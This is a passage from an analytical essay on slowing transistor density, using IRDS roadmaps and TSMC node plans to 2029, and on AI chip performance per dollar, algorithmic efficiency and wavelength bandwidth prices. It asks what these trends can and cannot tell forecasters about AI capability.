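| 2020 | 48 | 51 (TSMC N5) |
| 2022 | 45 | 45 (TSMC N3) |
| 2025 | 42 | 50 (Intel 18A) |
| 2028 | 40 | – |

Density growth has slowed less than the miss in 2025 suggests. The densest rows on Intel's 18A are 160 nanometres high, compared with 210 on N5. The gate pitch is almost the same, so by Bohr's formula 18A's logic is about a third denser.

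IRDS's *Lithography* (2022) delayed the previous edition's gate pitch targets by three years, moving 42 nanometres from 2025 to 2028 and 40 nanometres from 2028 to 2031. It still expected the finest wires to reach a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring wires) of 8 nanometres in 2028 and shrink no further. From 2031 it relies on stacking transistors, with two tiers in 2031, four in 2034 and six in 2037. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) kept these tables and warned that stacking would require a roughly tenfold reduction in defects per printed layer with each node, a much faster improvement than manufacturers achieve now.

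According to a later review of the roadmap by an outside forecaster, the 8-nanometre date has slipped to 2033, with 7 nanometres following in 2034. The change must have come after the 2023 update. *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies from Cell Parasitics* (2026), which takes its dimensions partly from the 2024 roadmap, provides indirect evidence of a delay. It assumes a half-pitch of 10 nanometres for the A10 ("1 nm") node and 9 nanometres for the A7 ("0.7 nm") node. The 2022 roadmap had 8 nanometres for both.

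The same study assumes that stacking transistors increases density by much less than a factor of two. Its A10 cells have a gate pitch of 46 nanometres and a row height of 80 nanometres, and its stacked A7 cells have a gate pitch of 44 nanometres and a row height of 63 nanometres. Each stacked cell therefore takes up 25% less area, which makes the logic 33% denser.

### A 2021 forecast and its author's own grades

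The forecaster who reported the slip had argued in late 2021 that transistor scaling was surprisingly robust, citing 50 years of data in which density doubled every two and a half years with little sign of slowing. People had so often predicted the end of scaling too early that the forecaster wanted better reasons before believing it this time. The forecaster also used the IRDS to estimate that chips would reach about a billion transistors per square millimetre around 2028.

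Four years later, the author concluded that the new data fitted either view but favoured a slowdown. The essay's biggest miss was the near-stagnation of SRAM, which the author thought it should have taken far more seriously. There had been a warning in 2020, when SRAM shrank much less than logic on TSMC's N5 process.

The original data also made progress look steadier than it was. The latest point on the 2021 chart used a mistaken density of 227 million for Apple's M1. At the chart's rate of growth, that error equals almost two years of progress.

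The essay was too pessimistic in saying that DRAM had stopped scaling, since density has kept doubling about once a decade. The author had also expected trends to end suddenly at a physical limit, but DRAM's density growth dropped abruptly to a slower pace and then continued at that pace. Several new kinds of memory that the essay had considered as replacements had little success. The author concluded that manufacturers usually prefer an unexciting extension of what they already make, such as DRAM with cells stacked in layers.

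A commenter on the essay gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI processors would do ten times as much work per joule by 2028. The author was more doubtful, and later passed on an estimate by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that efficiency had risen about 2.9-fold so far and was on course to rise roughly eightfold.

### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC's announced density gains are smaller than those of recent years. Keller, who runs TSMC's North American business, promised in *Proliferating AI Advancements* (2025) that A14 would be about 20% denser than N2 and enter volume production in 2028. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that A16, which has backside power and is meant for AI processors, slipped from 2026 to 2027. TSMC says the process will be ready in 2026 but that customers will start volume production in 2027.

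The table converts each gain to a yearly rate using the difference in calendar years. TSMC compares A16 with N2P, a variant of N2 that it promotes for speed and power rather than density, so the table counts A16's gain from N2.

| Step | Density gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (2025) to A16 (2027), mixed chip | 7–10% | 3–5% | 15–20 years |
| N2 (2025) to A14 (2028), mixed chip | 20% | 6% | 11 years |
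| N2 (2025) to A14 (2028), logic | 23% | 7% | 10 years |
| A14 (2028) to A13 (2029), logic | 6% | 6% | 12 years |
| A16 (2027) to A12 (2029), mixed chip | about 20% (not announced) | 10% | 8 years |

TSMC has given no figure for A12. The 20% follows from Tom's Hardware's expectation that A12 will improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2.

From N5 to N2, logic density rose about 13% a year and mixed density about 8%. The planned 7% a year for logic is therefore a sharp slowdown, while growth in mixed density slows only a little. If A14 starts early in 2028, its gains would be 8% a year for mixed chips and 10% for logic, which would remove the slowdown for mixed chips but not for logic.

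A14's density gain for a mixed chip is almost as large as its gain for logic alone, which suggests that SRAM will start shrinking again. TSMC's mixed chip is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If the logic becomes 23% denser, the other half has to become 17% denser for the whole chip to gain 20%. If the analogue circuits stay the same size, the SRAM has to become 32% denser, which is more than it gained in total from N5 to N2. TSMC's figure is approximate, but even an 18% overall gain would need SRAM to be about 25% denser.

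A14's logic gain would bring TSMC's densest logic to roughly 325 million transistors per square millimetre, a third of what the 2021 forecaster derived from the roadmap for about the same year. In 2024, Scotten Jones forecast on SemiWiki that density would reach 757 million by 2034, with stacked transistors arriving around 2029, but TSMC's nodes for 2029 still use nanosheets. Reaching 757 million from 325 million in six years would take growth of 15% a year. Jones's density estimates tend to be higher than those used here, so the required growth would be slower.

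The 2020 roadmap also forecast that chipmakers would have machines with the higher aperture of 0.55 in time for 2025 production. TSMC does not plan to use them for any node through 2029. Kevin Zhang calls them very expensive and says his engineers keep finding ways to do without them. The roadmap had noted that cost might lead chipmakers to use several exposures on existing machines instead. Intel plans to use the new machines for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028.

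### Wavelength prices to 2032

For long-distance bandwidth, TeleGeography forecasts that the price of a 400 Gbps wavelength on key routes will fall by an average of 16% a year from 2025 to 2032, according to Schult. That would leave the price at 30% of its 2025 level. The forecast decline is faster than the recent 11% a year for 100 Gbps, partly because the 400 Gbps service is newer and carriers still give only a small discount for the larger capacity. For example, if the price of 400 Gbps between London and New York fell from 3.8 to 3 times the 100 Gbps price by 2032, and the 100 Gbps price fell 13% a year, the 400 Gbps price would fall 16% a year.

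The forecast probably leaves out most of the 2026 shortage. Schult published it on 10 June 2026 but used prices from the end of 2025, five months before RETN reported a 50% rise in equipment prices. He mentions a different supply risk, that the large cloud companies may sell fewer fibre pairs. Fibre prices in China had already risen sharply by January, so TeleGeography could have known about part of the problem.

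A temporary shortage would delay the fall in prices without changing the 2032 figure much. Even if expensive equipment left the 2032 price 20% higher than forecast, prices would fall by an average of 14% a year instead of 16%. Delayed cables or a lack of competitors could matter more, as they did on the Marseille–Singapore route.

### What Huang and Zhang each measure

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said for years that Moore's law is over, referring mainly to cost. When customers complained about the price of Nvidia's new graphics cards in 2022, he answered that wafers had become much more expensive and that buyers could no longer expect the same performance for half the price every year and a half. The evidence on transistor costs largely supports him. But Nvidia benefits if customers accept that chips will not get cheaper, and if they look to its designs and software for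 progress instead of waiting for better transistors.

Zhang told Tom's Hardware that TSMC can keep up its current pace beyond A14. He put that pace at about 20% more density, 30% better power efficiency and 15% more performance per generation. Customers cannot get the full efficiency and performance gains at the same time. For A14, TSMC offers either 10–15% more speed at the same power or 25–30% less power at the same speed.

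A chip that uses 30% less power for the same work does 43% more work per joule. Over the three years from N2 to A14, that is 13% a year, twice the rate for density. Zhang says data-centre customers are adopting new nodes faster for this reason, because electricity is their largest cost. TSMC has an interest in this argument, because it needs customers to pay for new designs and more expensive wafers even when each transistor costs as much as before. Huang's complaint about wafer prices was partly about TSMC, which made the chips for those graphics cards.

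SPIE's *Chip manufacturers discuss advanced lithography challenges and solutions* covers a February 2024 talk in which Intel's Ann Kelleher forecast a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. Nvidia's Rubin already has 336 billion transistors on two dies, so a package with six such dies would reach a trillion without any increase in density or fall in cost per transistor.

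## What the trends can and cannot tell AI forecasters

Transistor density is only one of several factors that determine what an AI model can do. A chip's design and number format (how many bits it uses for each number) determine how many operations its transistors perform per second, and its price determines how many operations a dollar buys. AI companies choose how much to spend, and their algorithms and data determine how capable a model they get for the money. Density has lately improved more slowly than any of the other factors.

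### Why performance per dollar has outpaced density

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Its researchers calculated a figure for each quarter from the sales and prices of 24 chips:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

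Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long has the same performance. The researchers adjusted prices for inflation and fitted an exponential curve to the twelve quarters of data.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Calculating growth from only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%. Over a longer period, Epoch AI found slower growth of 33% a year, a doubling every 2.46 years, among 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021.

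Performance per dollar can rise much faster than transistor density, as it did with Blackwell. By Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell-generation GB300 provides 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. That gain is the product of changes in transistors per square millimetre, performance per transistor and square millimetres per dollar. If Blackwell's two dies are the size of Rubin's, it has about 130 million transistors per square millimetre, a third more than the H100. The other two changes together must then have multiplied performance per dollar by about 1.8, so density contributed about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Better manufacturing probably explains little of even that third, because TSMC makes both chips with N5-family processes.

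Some of the 49% does not come from engineering. The H100 itself appears to improve by a quarter over the period, partly because Epoch AI lowered its assumed price from $30,000 to $26,000 and partly because of general inflation. The estimate also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, without the large margin that Nvidia charges. Google's TPU v6e therefore scores almost six times as high as the H100, and the average rises whenever spending shifts towards such chips.

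Chip designers can also gain a lot from number formats and specialised circuits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data up to 2023, that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores (circuits built for the matrix multiplications in AI) is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That is a fivefold gain in the score above, since each number has half as many bits. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, says that 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Rubin, but only twice as fast on older chips. If so, Rubin scores 2.2 times as high at 8 bits as at 16 with the same transistors, while older chips score the same at both.

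Peak performance is an imperfect guide to useful work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also reflects memory and the connections between chips, which a peak rate does not measure.

### Two forecasts that relied on hardware

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimated when companies could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* quotes a passage in which she assumed that effective computing performance per dollar would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025. It also reports that she expected the improvement to level off after about six orders of magnitude from 2020. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, so at her rate the levelling-off would come around 2070.

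Her rate matched the record for GPUs up to 2021 almost exactly. It was too slow for the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, whose performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years (interval 1.4 to 2.3). The comparison is rough, since she was forecasting effective performance and Epoch AI measures peak performance. Recent chips provide almost no evidence about the levelling-off, because even six years of growth at 49% a year is only an 11-fold gain, about one of her six orders of magnitude.

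*Predicting GPU Performance* estimates a limit on the speed of GPUs. Its model explains the speed of 1,948 GPUs with two variables, process size and the number of cores, and projects both forward until they reach their limits. In the model, transistors stop shrinking at between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, most likely around 2030. Designers can keep adding cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each. The model predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second without tensor cores.

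Chips have already reached the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's hardware data give 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for AMD's MI325X, released in 2024, and 0.8 × 10¹⁴ for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025. According to Epoch AI, as of late October 2026 Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin, so Blackwell was its main product for most of that year. The forecast could still come true, because the top of the range is six times the MI325X's speed and the predicted plateau has not begun.

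But AI developers mostly no longer use 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's prices and scores imply that an H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is the top of the predicted range. A forecaster who treated the top of that range as a limit on AI computing would have been wrong before the forecast period began.

The assumed limit on transistors is also doubtful. Epoch AI used process size, the figure in a node's name, because it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor in the past. But the planned A7 ("0.7 nm") node still has a gate pitch of about 44 nanometres, so a process size of 0.7 nm would not mean that transistors had shrunk to the size of an atom.

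Epoch AI also appears to make an arithmetic error when converting the ceiling to prices. It gives the ceiling as 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years, but that is how many operations the whole chip would perform in that time, so the figure holds only if the chip costs a dollar. At $10,000 a chip, the ceiling would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

### Money and algorithms

Buyers spent $3.8 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's data in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, a 16-fold increase. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold each quarter rose about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three quarters of that growth.

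This split depends heavily on the starting date. From the first quarter of 2024, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, contributing almost equally. That period excludes the 2023 rush for H100s, which raised spending with little change in performance per dollar, but includes the later arrival of Blackwell. For the leading AI companies, spending growth probably still contributes more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

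Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

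The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lower k raises the share of progress attributed to algorithms.

The table puts the rates on a common scale:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logic density, N5 to N2 | 13% | 0.2 |
| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 49% | 0.6 |
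| Spending on AI chips, 2023–2025 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute saved by algorithms and data | about 6-fold | 2.6 |

Density is already part of performance per dollar, so only the last three rows can be added together. Algorithms and data account for 56% of their total, spending for 31% and performance per dollar for 13%. These shares are only a rough guide to what goes into training, because the spending figure covers all AI chips, including those that serve users. Using Ho and colleagues' full range for algorithms, the share for algorithms and data could be anywhere from zero to about three quarters.

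Evidence from inside a leading company also favours algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities, according to a Chinese report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

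Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in only about four days.

Kaplan's data also show capability rising without better pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, but the gains did not require a larger pretrained model.

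The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic also has an interest in low figures for its own models, because they support its request that regulators lower the threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

Hardware still matters, because companies need computing power to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. So Anthropic's training runs could be modest even though its spending is growing fast.

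Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending that trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but that is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, some of the progress in the algorithms row would not have happened without cheaper chips and bigger budgets. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the effect on companies' own measurements is small, because they probably measure progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

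### Where long-distance bandwidth matters

AI companies need long-distance links to copy data between sites, train one model at several sites and serve users. Schult describes the 400 Gbps wavelength as the basic unit for these uses. Cloud companies use such links to copy training data between continents, and newer firms lease them when they open GPU clusters in new places. One wavelength can carry a petabyte (a million gigabytes) in 5.6 hours and costs roughly $20,000 a month between London and New York.

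Training a model at two sites needs more capacity, but the link would still cost far less than the chips. Each site can work on different data, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and send those changes to the other site before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 16 terabits in each direction. If the exchange can take ten seconds, the sites need 1.6 Tbps, or four 400 Gbps wavelengths, which would cost about $80,000 a month at the London–New York price. If each site has 100,000 chips at $26,000 each, the chips cost $87 million a month when spread over five years. That is about a thousand times as much as the link, so a tenfold change in bandwidth prices would hardly affect the decision to train this way.

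Distance limits training across sites more than price does, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre however cheap the capacity is. Chips that exchange data many times within a single step must therefore sit close together, on short links to which submarine cable and wavelength prices don't apply. Developers can reduce the problem by having sites exchange changes less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the two sites in the example would need only 16 Gbps on average, though the model may learn less from each step.

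Larger data centres also reduce the need to split a training run across sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, much faster than wavelength prices have fallen.

Sending a model's text to users takes very little bandwidth. A model that writes 50 words a second sends about 2.4 kilobits per second, so a 400 Gbps wavelength could carry over 160 million replies at once, or 16 million if addressing and encryption multiply the data tenfold. The chips that generate the text cost far more than the links that deliver it. Video takes thousands of times as much bandwidth as text, so bandwidth prices could affect what video services companies offer.

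Long-distance bandwidth prices therefore say little about how capable AI will become.

### What a forecaster can do with the two trends

The case for using the chip trend is strongest for forecasts of ten years or more, because spending cannot keep growing as it has. At the 2023–2025 rate, annual spending on AI chips would reach about $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the world's entire economic output. At the slower rate since early 2024, it would reach that level around 2036. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, AI companies will depend on algorithms and cheaper computing for further progress.

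Several ways to make computing cheaper will have run out or nearly run out by 2040. At current margins, competition could cut the price of AI processors by a factor of four at most, and only once. Numbers that are already 4 or 8 bits long can halve in length two or three more times. After that, performance per dollar depends on better designs and on the cost of a transistor, which has almost stopped falling. AI forecasts that extend the 49% trend to 2040 assume that designers will find replacements for these one-time gains. The trends in density and cost per transistor are good reasons to expect slower growth, and they are easier to predict than progress in algorithms because manufacturers announce their nodes years ahead.

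For the next few years, though, both trends are nearly useless for predicting capability. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In their formula, a 49% rise in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 1.49, or 0.07 units. If performance per dollar had not improved and everything else had stayed the same, the frontier would still have advanced by 0.48 units a year. The uncertainty about algorithms is much larger than that difference, since estimates of their contribution range from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

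The timing of recent AI progress does not follow hardware either. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, while the performance per dollar of new chips barely changed. Their method often detects accelerations in simulated data that contain none, so the date is uncertain. But they also showed that extending the capability trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because companies adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Perfect knowledge of chip density and bandwidth prices would not have corrected that forecast.
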